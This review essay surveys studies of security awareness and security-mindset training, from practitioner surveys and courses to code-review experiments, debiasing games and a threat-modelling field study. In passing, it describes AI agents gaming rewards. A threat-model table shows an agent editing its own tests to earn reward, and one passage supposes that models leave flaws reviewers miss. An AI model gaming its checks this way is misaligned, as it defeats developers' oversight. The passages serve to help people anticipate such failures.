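*I Never Thought about Securing my Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of practitioners' awareness of security and privacy. One later paper gives the number of participants as 83 and another as 72, but both report that the survey found low awareness. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes 15 interviews at European start-ups, in which practitioners also drew pictures. Most lacked the understanding they would need to secure a system in use, and more than a third felt unsure about the subject.

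The largest of these surveys, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), collected anonymous answers from 139 people, mostly machine learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. About 82% said they had knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire but declined to fill it in because they felt they knew too little or the topic was irrelevant to them, so knowledge among practitioners in general may well be lower.

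The most encouraging result for anyone considering a course is that the 40 participants who claimed to know about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the specific attacks in the questionnaire than the 99 who did not. Their organisations also had more safeguards in place, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0024). Grosse and colleagues sometimes write as if knowledge had led to the safeguards, but they also call the relationship between knowledge and concern a chicken-and-egg problem, since worried people learn more. People may also learn about attacks because their employer already defends against them. The comparison did not adjust for differences between workplaces. Organisations that had used models for longer tended to have more safeguards, and perhaps also had more staff who had learned about attacks.

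A longer list of safeguards also doesn't necessarily make a system safer, as in Yudkowsky's example of a programmer who keeps seven encryption keys on one disk. The survey counted up to seven kinds of safeguards, including documentation and incident response plans, but didn't examine how good they were.

Concern is also a poor measure of understanding. As a check, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern about it. Others had good reasons to be unconcerned about a real attack. One participant's organisation trained its models on data from its own clinical studies, which an outsider would find hard to tamper with. Someone who works out who could reach the data and decides the risk is low has done what a threat model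 requires, but would score lower on a survey of concern than someone who worries about everything.

Actual attacks seem to have been uncommon. About 17% of the participants said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems, but only five people described a case that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Two of those cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that they were deliberate. The clearest case of hostile intent involved insiders at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the job of labelling training data.

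### Why the defences were missing

Researchers had usually attributed the lack of defences to missing knowledge. To look for other causes, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people already interested in the subject. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. The participants' explanations and those in the earlier studies fall into four groups: missing knowledge, no assigned responsibility, no incentive and no usable tools.

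Participants who knew little about attacks on machine learning often did not realize there was anything to learn. Several understood that training data could leak but had never considered that a model could be attacked, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Employers' mandatory security training covered passwords, access to data and fraudulent emails. No participant had encountered attacks on machine learning in such training or in an online course, and some had heard of them only through podcasts or social media. When the interviewers explained the danger, several participants said they would like to learn more, but they were being paid $89 for the interview, which may have made them more likely to express interest.

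Three participants had studied adversarial machine learning at university. Each could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a concrete defence. Three people are too few to judge university teaching by, but course designers could take this as a reason to have participants repair a system as well as break it.

People who know about a danger may still think dealing with it is someone else's job. Mink and colleagues found that companies had not made clear who was responsible for defending a model. Machine learning teams and security teams worked separately, as did teams handling different stages of the same model. Some organisations in the Microsoft interviews passed the responsibility to their suppliers, and one respondent whose organisation bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to make it robust. Teaching an engineer to recognise a flaw that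 lies between two teams does not give that engineer the authority to fix it.

Most organisations gave developers little incentive to work on adversarial machine learning. All 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews said that the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. Mink and colleagues' participants mostly learned what a project, employer or client required, and hardly anyone required knowledge of adversarial attacks. One participant, for example, had taken security certificates to convince big clients that the company cared about privacy. The exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence, who regularly faced such attacks and whose team had to persuade its suppliers that they were real. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues found more safeguards in organisations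 that had already suffered an attack or expected one.

The remaining obstacle is a lack of usable tools. Mink and colleagues' participants complained that research papers were hard to follow and harder to apply, and that there was little ready-made software for defending a model. Better teaching could help with the papers, but the defences themselves are part of the problem. Attackers who know how a defence works have beaten many of the published ones, and defences with mathematical guarantees often make a model less accurate, more complex or larger. Machine learning developers usually have nothing as well tested as the one-way hash, so even a well-trained developer might identify a weakness and have no good way to remove it.

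Training directly addresses only the missing knowledge. These studies can't establish how much of the problem that is, because Mink and colleagues set out to identify obstacles and deliberately did not measure how common each one is. The obstacles also reinforce one another. If people learn what their employers reward, they lack knowledge partly because they lack an incentive to acquire it. That would fit elspood's experience of incentives in software companies, and field studies of workplace training test the idea more directly. Missing knowledge also weakens incentives, because a client or manager who has never heard of an attack will not demand protection against it. Training a few of the people who write the requirements might therefore achieve more than training many of those who carry them out.

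### More recent studies

Recent papers add less to these findings than their dates suggest. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes practitioners' security awareness as low and attributes much of this to how little training universities provide. It bases this assessment on earlier studies, including the 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues, so it doesn't show that awareness was still low in 2025.

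*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) again used interviews with people in industry. One of its hypotheses was that practitioners teach themselves about attacks through capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Another was that time, money and ethics affect whether companies adopt security practices. Six years earlier, the Microsoft researchers had concentrated on missing tools and guidance. The new attention to time and money suggests that researchers now take non-technical obstacles more seriously, but it isn't evidence of whether companies do.

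A newer concern is that developers may stop thinking about security because an AI system writes their code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines this by interviewing developers who use AI coding assistants. The study distinguishes preventive behaviour, such as checking inputs while writing a program, from reactive behaviour, which begins only after a test or report reveals a problem. It also allows that an assistant may make developers more attentive, for instance by pointing out a flaw. Another category covers developers who formed their ideas about security before they started using AI tools. If that early grounding matters, newcomers who have always worked with an assistant may need more practice than their older colleagues in finding flaws unaided.

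These developers use AI systems rather than build them, but capabilities researchers also write code with assistants. A course for them could include reviewing code an assistant wrote, where the false assumption would come from the assistant rather than from them.

### Do frontier researchers resemble these samples?

None of these studies was designed to sample the companies that build the most capable models, whose staff probably know more about attacks than the participants did. Only two of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews built machine learning systems from scratch. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants worked on things like sales forecasts and product recommendations, and had few colleagues who knew about attacks. Frontier companies employ security teams and red teams, and some of their founders helped start the research on attacks. Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba,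 who later co-founded OpenAI, co-wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an influential 2014 paper showing that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Most capabilities researchers at such a company have probably heard that models can be attacked.

The other obstacles could easily be as large at a frontier company, or larger. A researcher there may know a great deal about attacks but be unsure who is responsible for checking a training environment, or have no reason to delay a run to check it. If so, an introduction to adversarial machine learning would teach these researchers what they already know without removing these obstacles. This is a guess based on the circumstances of their work, and a survey of frontier staff might contradict it.

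Such a survey would also have to ask about different dangers. Siva Kumar and colleagues limited their interviews to failures caused by a malicious attacker and explicitly excluded reward hacking. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, and only 6.5% of Grosse and colleagues' participants used that method. So low awareness of poisoning among people who build sales forecasts is weak evidence about whether people who design rewards for AI agents question those rewards.

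Grosse and colleagues also found that participants often failed to distinguish an attack from an ordinary malfunction. Some thought that evasion mattered but was not a security issue, and one attributed it to overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely. To a security specialist, this confusion could lead to the wrong defence. It may matter less for catastrophic risk, if Yudkowsky is right that the danger does not depend on hostile intent. It is useful for developers to ask how a model could go wrong even if they don't consider whether anyone intends it to.

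A survey could test for this habit by giving researchers the description of a training environment with a known flaw, asking how a model might earn reward without doing the task, and counting how many find the flaw. This would be more informative than asking whether they think about how their systems might fail, because most would probably say yes. The survey could then ask whose job it would be to fix the flaw, and whether they would expect thanks for delaying a training run to do so. If most of them found the flaw but could not name anyone responsible for fixing it, their company would have little reason to start with a course.

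## Controlled experiments and courses: can people be taught to look for flaws?

Teachers have tried to teach security mindset since at least 2007, but much of their evidence consists of students' opinions, or of tests that the same students took before and after a lesson. The evidence is stronger on the simpler question of whether programmers find more flaws when someone tells them to look.

### A course built around the habit

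Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, taught the course that Schneier praised in 2008. It is based on the idea that students need practice looking for security flaws, because users and developers can easily see when a product is slow or lacks a feature but may never notice that it is insecure. The University of Washington's *Security Reviews* (2007), an early version of the assignment, required students to review three new products in a term and present the results in class. They could speculate about how a product worked and did not have to find a working attack. In weeks when they were not presenting, they wrote short comments on other students' reviews and suggested further attacks.

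A year later Kohno moved the exercise to a public blog, where each student had to post something every week. The course's instructions, posted on the same blog as the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*, required each review to name at least two things worth protecting, two possible adversaries or threats, and two weaknesses. The review then had to propose defences and judge how serious the risks were, which made it a short threat model. Students who had to guess how a product worked were required to state the guess, because they were then reviewing something like the product and not the product itself. This rule is probably the most useful part of the exercise for a machine learning researcher, since it makes people separate what they know about a system from what they assume.

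One student wrote about collecting her car from a dealership after a service. The attendant handed it over when she gave her last name, and she considered how a thief could use this. Schneier says in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), the magazine version of his essay, that one could quibble with her analysis, but that the important thing was to notice the security arrangement and question it. Other students reviewed traffic lights, smart pill boxes and the security of their own dormitories.

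Kohno gave his students two reasons to care about the security mindset. First, much of the technology in the course would be out of date within ten years, but the mindset would still apply to whatever replaced it. Second, engineers have to notice a security problem before they can ask a specialist for help. That reason applies directly to capabilities researchers, who mainly need to know when to call an expert.

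By 2010 an online forum had replaced the blog, because Kohno wanted more discussion. The University of Washington's *The Context for Security* compares the forum to learning French by moving to France, and suggests that students might start thinking about security in the shower or while walking the dog. It also offers 12 points for each article, with extra credit for early ones. If the aim is a lasting habit, the points are a weakness, because they stop prompting students to look for flaws when the course ends. Carleton College's 2024 assignment, *Practicing your security mindset*, has the same limitation. It gives three points for each of two posts in a chat channel, where a sentence or two is usually enough and a dull observation earns the same marks as a serious flaw.

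Kohno also tried teaching through fiction. *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (Kohno and Johnson, 2011) describes an exercise in which groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology, outlined a story about it set in the near future, and wrote two or three pages on what they had learned. One suggested subject was a monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's blood sugar over the internet. A student planning that story might ask what happens if the parent is controlling, if a bug reports an emergency that does not exist, or if the child wants to eat a biscuit in secret. Only some of these problems involve an attacker, and others come from the designers' assumptions about the device's users. The exercise is therefore closer than most to the harder half of security mindset, which is questioning assumptions.

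Kohno and Johnson judged the exercise a success based on student feedback and what they call their subjective observations. Many students enjoyed it, though some were surprised to find creative writing in an advanced computer science course. They also note that a story can explore only one or two issues in depth. They do not report comparing these students with others who did something else, or checking later whether graduates looked for flaws in systems they built. Security mindset was still the first topic listed for Kohno's course in 2023, according to the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / CSE M 584* page. The teachers now assign the fiction exercise only occasionally because they give priority to other exercises, according to the university's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*.

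### How researchers score adversarial thinking

The skill is hard to test properly, partly because few people have defined it precisely enough to measure. Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, noted that many writers equate adversarial thinking with thinking like a hacker. Seth Hamman gives a more specific definition in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (2022), based on a psychological theory that divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. He matches these to three abilities of a hacker, which are technical knowledge, an unconventional view of what a system could be used for, and strategic reasoning about where and when to attack.

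Hamman concentrated on the strategic part, which he thought teachers were most likely to overlook. He proposed to teach it with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions. His students analyse the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, when a Japanese convoy could sail north or south of an island and the American general George Kenney had to decide which side to search first. The numbers below are the days of bombing the convoy would face.

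| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 1 | 3 |

This example shows why it helps to start with what the opponent wants. The Japanese commander wants as few days of bombing as possible, and for him the northern route is never worse and sometimes better. Kenney should therefore expect the convoy to go north and search there, even if he hopes for the three days of bombing that the southern route could allow.

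Another exercise asks everyone to choose a number from 1 to 100, with a prize for whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Two thirds of the highest possible average is about 67, so no one should choose a higher number. If everyone realises this, no one should go above 45, and the same reasoning can be repeated down to 1. Real players usually stop after a step or two. Students learn to predict how far an opponent will actually reason instead of assuming perfect logic.

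*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* (Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of students before and after two hours of game theory lessons. The students became significantly better at anticipating what other people would do, and they liked the subject. One student quoted in *NSA Cyber Curriculum Development Initiative* (Hamman and Hopkinson, 2017) said that game theory had discouraged them from assuming an opponent would be "a complete idiot". Hamman then turned the lessons into a module for other teachers, and a textbook from his university, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, calls game theory "a proven way" to improve strategic reasoning.

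The module's own test shows how much that claim depends on the choice of measure. Katz, in *Adversarial Thinking*, describes using the module in 2019 with 21 students at Georgia Southern University, over five class sessions. Before and after, each student advised an imaginary company that feared an employee would copy its customer data. The data pile up from Monday to Friday, so a theft on Monday costs the company one point and a theft on Friday five. The student has 100 hours to divide among the five daily logs, and each hour spent on a day's log adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft on that day. Catching the thief earns ten points. Hamman's team had earlier asked 33 computer science students to play the thief. About 36% of them chose Tuesday, 46% Wednesday and 18% Thursday, and none chose Monday or Friday. A defender's score is

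Σ *aᵢ* [10*dᵢ* − *vᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)],

where *aᵢ* is the share of thieves who chose day *i*, *dᵢ* is the defender's chance of catching a theft on that day, and *vᵢ* is the number of points a successful theft would cost. A final step converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

Of the 19 students whose results Katz compared, 16 improved, which is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0012). But Katz reports no comparison group that did the exercise twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the problem twice. A few students may also have guessed what their teacher hoped to see.

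A deeper problem is that people can score high without good strategy. The results below apply the formula to three ways of dividing the hours.

| Hours from Monday to Friday | Score on the exercise | Company's expected result if the thief knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 100 | −5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 43 | −2 |
| 7, 14, 21, 27, 31 | 42 | −0.35 |

A student who watches only on Wednesday gets the perfect score, because that plan works best against the 33 students who played the thief. A thief who learned of this plan would wait until Friday and take everything. The last allocation leaves a well-informed thief almost nothing to gain on any day, yet it scores slightly worse than splitting the hours equally. The exercise therefore measures how well a student predicts other students. That skill is useful against human criminals whose habits are known, but full security mindset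 requires nearly the opposite, a design that does not depend on correctly guessing what the opponent will do.

Game theory also leaves out the creative part of Hamman's definition, the ability to see an unintended use for a system. In the exercise, the company has already identified the thief, the data and the five opportunities for theft. Hay's objection to AIXI, that the agent would seize its own reward channel, was valuable because nobody had already listed that option.

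Other researchers have looked for more detailed measures. Young and Krishnamurthi gave beginners questions about computer systems far beyond their technical knowledge, to see whether people can reason about attacks before they know how to build anything. *Student Misconceptions about Cybersecurity Concepts* describes 25 interviews in which students from three institutions thought aloud about security scenarios. Listening to someone reason can reveal a hidden assumption that wouldn't show up in a numerical score, but it takes much longer, and different listeners may mark the same answer differently. A course for capabilities researchers would probably need both kinds of test.

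### What happens when someone asks for security

Experiments with programmers have a more convincing measure, because a piece of code either contains a particular flaw or does not. The best-known ones are about password storage, which Yudkowsky also uses as an example. In the first, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write the part of a website that registers users. The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely and gave the other half no instructions about security.

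The full laboratory study had 40 students. According to the summary in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), none of the 20 who received the plain description stored passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for security achieved some level of it. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. Many students in the second group must have known something about hashing, and there is no reason to think the first group knew less.

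Students who had ignored security often explained that they would have taken more care if they had been working for a real company. Naiakshina and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2019 study, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, by hiring freelance developers online. Like the students, the freelancers generally stored passwords securely only when the client asked. Some who did try to protect the passwords used outdated methods, and others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can easily reverse. A further study in 2020 recruited developers employed by German companies. They did better than the students and the freelancers, but asking them for security still made a significant difference. The finding has now held up with three kinds of participant, more than most results in this field.

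Braz and colleagues asked whether the same is true of people who check code someone else wrote. This matters for AI companies, where colleagues commonly review a change before it takes effect. In an online experiment, 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, reviewed about 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws: the program wrote the user's private details to a log file if the database returned an error, and it hashed passwords with MD5, an old function that attackers can now defeat.

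The software assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third also received a checklist of 22 questions, two of which pointed towards the planted flaws. The fourth group's checklist had only seven questions, all relevant to this code.

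| Instructions | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to look for security problems tripled the share who found at least one flaw, from 24% (8 of 33) among those with no special instructions to 72% (84 of 117) among everyone else. That is a large effect for one short instruction. The paper says the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which rose from 8:25 to 84:33, and not a ratio of probabilities.

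The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instructions worked. Reviewers who had received no instructions and missed the logging flaw most often said they had been focusing on something else, such as the structure of the code. Three people who missed the MD5 flaw said that finding it was not their responsibility, much like the developers in the interview studies. Once reviewers were looking for flaws, the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Most of the instructed reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw and explained why said they had not known enough. One reviewer had thought MD5 was a good choice.

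The checklists made no significant difference, but they may still be useful. The gap between 61% and 68% for the MD5 flaw is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28. In one earlier experiment, students using a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other experiments found no significant difference. A checklist probably adds much less than the instruction to look.

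The experiment may overstate how useful the instruction would be at work, for two reasons. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The researchers had also removed every other defect they could find from the code, so that nothing would distract from the planted flaws. The experiment therefore could not have detected whether reviewers who spend more time on security miss ordinary errors, as they may do.

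### Why a prompt is not a habit

A company could copy Braz and colleagues' instruction by adding a line to the form that reviewers fill in. This would take almost no effort and might achieve more than a course, so anyone who proposes training should explain what it would add beyond the instruction.

An instruction to look for flaws helps only where somebody thought to include it. Kohno and Johnson make a similar point about threat modelling, which they say works only if people know there might be a need for it. Someone who writes "look for security problems" on a code review form already knows that such code can have them. Nobody may think to add a similar line to the form for a new reward function, because nobody has yet seen that kind of reward function fail. A researcher in the habit of looking for flaws would do so without the instruction.

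The results for the two groups of reviewers suggest that about 72% of these developers can find at least one of the flaws when asked to look, but only 24% do so unasked. So roughly a third of those who have the ability use it spontaneously, compared with the half assumed in the hypothetical calculation earlier. The share may be lower in AI development, because using MD5 is a well-known mistake that a reviewer can recognise without being in the habit of looking for flaws. Only one in 33 noticed the less familiar logging flaw.

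Prompts can also lose their effect with repetition. Each participant in these experiments saw the request once, for a task that probably took only hours. An engineer who sees the same sentence on every review for a year may stop reading it. Habits fade too, and trials of workplace training against fraudulent emails have measured how fast. But the password and code review experiments cannot show whether the effects of prompts or habits last longer.

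To separate the effects of training and prompting, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could train half of a group of engineers, wait some months, and then have everyone review a design, asking only half of the trained and half of the untrained engineers to look for flaws. If the trained engineers did better than the untrained only when asked, the course would have taught knowledge without the habit of using it, and the company should combine it with prompts. If they did better only when not asked, the course would have taught the habit, and a prompt could replace it wherever the company knows one is needed. None of the experiments on programmers described here used this design.

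### Learning to doubt one's own judgement

Psychologists have come closer to testing a habit, though their experiments studied errors of judgement rather than security. The experiments are relevant to the harder half of security mindset, which is examining the assumptions behind a favourite design. Doing this means resisting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

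*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) reports two large experiments in which participants either watched a training video or played a computer game that showed them their own biases and gave them practice and personal feedback. The biases included confirmation bias, anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number one sees) and the bias blind spot (believing that other people are more biased than oneself). The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. These are large effects for a single session, and the advantage of the games suggests that a course should have people make mistakes and then see them, instead of only hearing about them.

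But the later test used the same general kind of questions as the training, so participants could recognise them as questions people often get wrong. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that clue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students on professional programmes. In their ordinary coursework, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. Because of the timetable, some students played the game before the case and others after it. Nobody told the students that the two were connected.

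Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the equivalent of launching, and their written answers suggested that they had done less to confirm their first idea. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the kind of training that some people want for capabilities researchers. The students applied the skill in a different setting, without being prompted, when deciding whether a technical system was safe. But the order in which they were trained depended on the timetable and was not randomized. The case was also a classroom exercise with a known right answer, and the students, unlike managers at an AI company with a release date, had nothing to lose by choosing caution.

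Hans Korteling and colleagues are less optimistic. In 2021 they searched for studies that had tested whether the effects of debiasing training last at least two weeks or carry over to other tasks. Only 12 were good enough to include, and only one examined transfer to a different context. Most of the 12 found that games had lasting benefits, but Korteling and colleagues still concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They also suspect that biases are too deeply rooted in the brain for training to remove. Their doubts about transfer are hard to dismiss, because almost all the evidence for it comes from one experiment.

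Premortems, in which people start by assuming that a plan has failed, are meant to raise doubt at the moment of decision rather than change people permanently. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people read a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan in more familiar ways, such as listing its pros and cons. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who did the premortem.

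Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The experiment did not establish whether the flu plan was good, and a premortem would presumably have lowered participants' confidence in an excellent plan too. An AI company would want to know whether premortems lower confidence in bad plans more than in good ones. One could test this by giving teams old plans, some that succeeded and some that failed for reasons the planners missed.

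Advocates of premortems often repeat a more impressive claim from Klein's 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Klein cited *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the participants in that research explained imaginary events, which have no true causes to check answers against. The researchers could count and classify the reasons people gave, but not score them as correct.

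They also found that people produced more reasons when told that the outcome was certain. Once certainty was held equal, it mattered little whether the event lay in the past or the future. This suggests that the leader of a premortem should announce that the plan has failed, because asking what might go wrong leaves open the possibility that nothing will. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, many developers who had missed a common flaw in some code found it after learning that the code contained one.

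### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

The experiments described so far mostly had people write code or check code that another person had written. AI companies now say that AI systems write most of their code, so their researchers' job is increasingly to decide what to ask for and whether to trust the result. An AI assistant could free reviewers to consider deeper questions, or it could lead them to assume that someone has already considered those questions.

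An early experiment pointed towards the second possibility. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with access to an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests produced fewer flaws. The assistant used an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and current systems make fewer elementary mistakes. Users may still be overconfident, though, since they have even less reason to check a system that is usually right.

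Rosalia Tufano and colleagues reported a controlled experiment in 2025 on a related kind of reliance. They asked 29 experienced developers to review programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review, and recorded more than 50 hours of work. Reviewers given the AI review agreed with most of the problems it identified, but they tended to focus on the code it flagged instead of searching the rest. They found more low-severity problems than reviewers working alone, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

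This fits with Braz and colleagues' finding that a general instruction to look for security problems widened reviewers' attention, while a list of specific problems seems to have narrowed it. A company that wants its researchers to stay alert might have them review a design before they see the AI system's comments, then compare the two reviews. The company could test this rule easily and wouldn't need to run a course.

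Neither experiment tested whether reviewers treat finished code from an AI system differently from equivalent code written by a person. This could matter because the two may contain different kinds of flaws. Braz and colleagues planted well-known mistakes that a careless programmer might make. A model trained to pass tests and win human approval may leave the flaws that tests and reviewers tend to miss, because training corrected the others. This is Yudkowsky's point about selection for odd states, applied to the reviewer. If he is right, a reviewer's record of catching human mistakes would be a poor predictor of how many of an AI system's mistakes they miss.

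### The distance to a new AI system

The experiments on programmers and reviewers could only score participants on flaws that someone already understood. The tasks were short, most participants were students or ordinary developers, and the systems were familiar, such as a registration page. A capabilities researcher may instead work for months on a training method that nobody has used before, and the whole field may share the dangerous assumption in it.

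Some of these differences may make frontier researchers better at finding flaws than the participants were, and others may make them worse. Frontier researchers are probably better than the average participant at reasoning about complicated systems, and they know their own designs far more thoroughly than a volunteer can know 160 lines of unfamiliar code. But they also have more invested in their designs. Participants in the code review experiment had no reason to defend the code, whereas a researcher who looks for flaws in a method may find that a year's work was wasted. The debiasing experiments come closest to reproducing this problem, but no participant's career depended on the answer.

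Getting better evidence would not require waiting for a catastrophe. A survey that asks frontier researchers to find a known flaw in a training environment would become an experiment if a random half of them took a course first. The flaw could be one that the environment's designers missed until a model exploited it, and researchers who had not heard of the case could receive the environment's description as part of their normal work. This would avoid the main weakness of planted flaws, because the designers who missed the flaw were presumably competent and trying to make the environment work. The same researchers could also review some sound environments, so that those who object to everything would not score well.

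Finding enough participants would be difficult but possible. Suppose that 20% of untrained researchers find such a flaw and that training raises this to 40%. With one flaw per person, an experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies could spare 160 researchers, but several could pool their staff, or fewer people could each review several environments over a year. Reviews spread over a year would also show whether the people who found flaws in the first month after a course were still finding them in the twelfth.

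## Field studies of security training at work

Experiments and university courses rarely measure whether people apply security training in their jobs, where deadlines and managers' demands make that harder. A few studies have followed employees for between three months and a year after training. Most are small and lack comparison groups, but they show which new habits lasted and what happened to the others. None of the studies described here took place at a frontier AI company.

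### Threat modelling in New York

The most favourable evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which protects the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the agency's 67 staff in 2017. The trainees averaged nearly 15 years' experience in information technology and security, but none had applied a threat modelling method before. The agency had relied mainly on commercial security products that met official guidelines.

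The method they learned, centre of gravity analysis, comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The user starts with an objective, identifies the one asset that everything else depends on, asks what could stop that asset from working, and plans a defence. The table shows these steps applied to an invented case, an environment in which an AI agent learns to write programs.

| Step | Question | Answer for the training environment |
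|---|---|---|
| Objective | What should the work achieve? | The agent learns to write programs that work |
| Assets | What supports the objective? | Tasks, tests, computers, activity logs |
| Centre of gravity | Which asset do the others depend on? | The tests, because they determine the reward |
| Critical capability | What does it do? | Tells working programs from broken ones |
| Critical requirement | What does it use to do that? | Test files that the agent cannot alter |
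| Critical vulnerability | What would stop the requirement from holding? | The agent has permission to change files in the tests' folder |
| Threat | What could take advantage of this, and what would it need? | An agent that tries many actions in training, and needs only to edit a test once and earn reward for it |
| Defence plan | What would remove the danger? | Run the tests on a computer the agent cannot reach |

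The method treats both accidents and attacks as threats, so an engineer could use it without believing that the AI is hostile. But none of its steps involves checking whether a different design would need fewer assumptions, the way one-way hashing does for passwords.

The teaching took two hours, starting with a one-hour class in which the trainees analysed the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* with the instructor's help, then an imaginary online shop without it. The instructor had spent four days watching the agency's staff at work, but kept the agency out of the examples so that nobody would simply repeat an approved answer. Each trainee then spent up to an hour alone with an interviewer, applying the method to their own job. Without being asked, 24 of the 25 said this session had helped them understand the method better than the class alone. The trainees took 37 minutes on average to get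 from an objective to a defence plan.

Together they proposed 147 protective measures. They said 33% of these were new, 31% would improve something the agency already did, and 36% were already in place. The paper's introduction combines the first two groups and describes 64% as new.

Some of the weaknesses the trainees found did not involve a hacker. Four trainees realised that their work depended on personal relationships with people in other parts of government, and that a change of staff could end the cooperation. None of them had thought of this as a vulnerability before. A non-technical administrative employee worked out the possible consequences of open permissions on a wiki and a shared drive. Finding these weaknesses is closer to discovering a false assumption than most of what security courses teach, and ordinary staff did it after very little instruction.

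Two of the agency's leaders judged the plans without knowing who had written them. They thought 24 of the 25 plans would probably deal with the threats, although they rated eight of those only "somewhat likely" to do so. They also considered 16 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a fictitious plan to check the judges, and both leaders rejected it.

The training's effects showed little sign of fading after a month. By then, 20 trainees said they were using ideas from the method in their daily work, and 21 had put at least one of their measures into practice. Their average score on four comprehension questions had risen from 69% to 78%, perhaps because they had been using what they learned. They still struggled with the terminology, and only 13 of the 25 could pick out a critical capability from three possible answers. Their confidence in their ability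 to reduce threats was about 26% higher than before the course, down from 30% immediately after it.

After 120 days the agency had introduced eight kinds of new protection from the trainees' plans, and Stevens and colleagues could measure the results of three:

- The agency began to require a second login step for 80 accounts. Intruders abroad tried to take over seven accounts with special privileges, and the second step stopped them at five.
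- It invited outside researchers to look for flaws in a public web service for 24 hours. Seventeen took part and found three flaws that nobody at the agency had known about.
- It installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers that it had not been watching, and the software detected 541 attempted intrusions, 59 of them critical.

These are real benefits, and few evaluations of security training have measured anything as concrete. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement the training caused. Stevens and colleagues point out that the new protections covered blind spots and came from the trainees' own plans. That is good evidence that the protections stopped the attacks, but the agency might have installed them anyway. A mayoral order created Cyber Command from an older city department's security division partway through the study, and a new agency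 might well have added protections that year without the course. The trainees were also volunteers, who may have been unusually keen.

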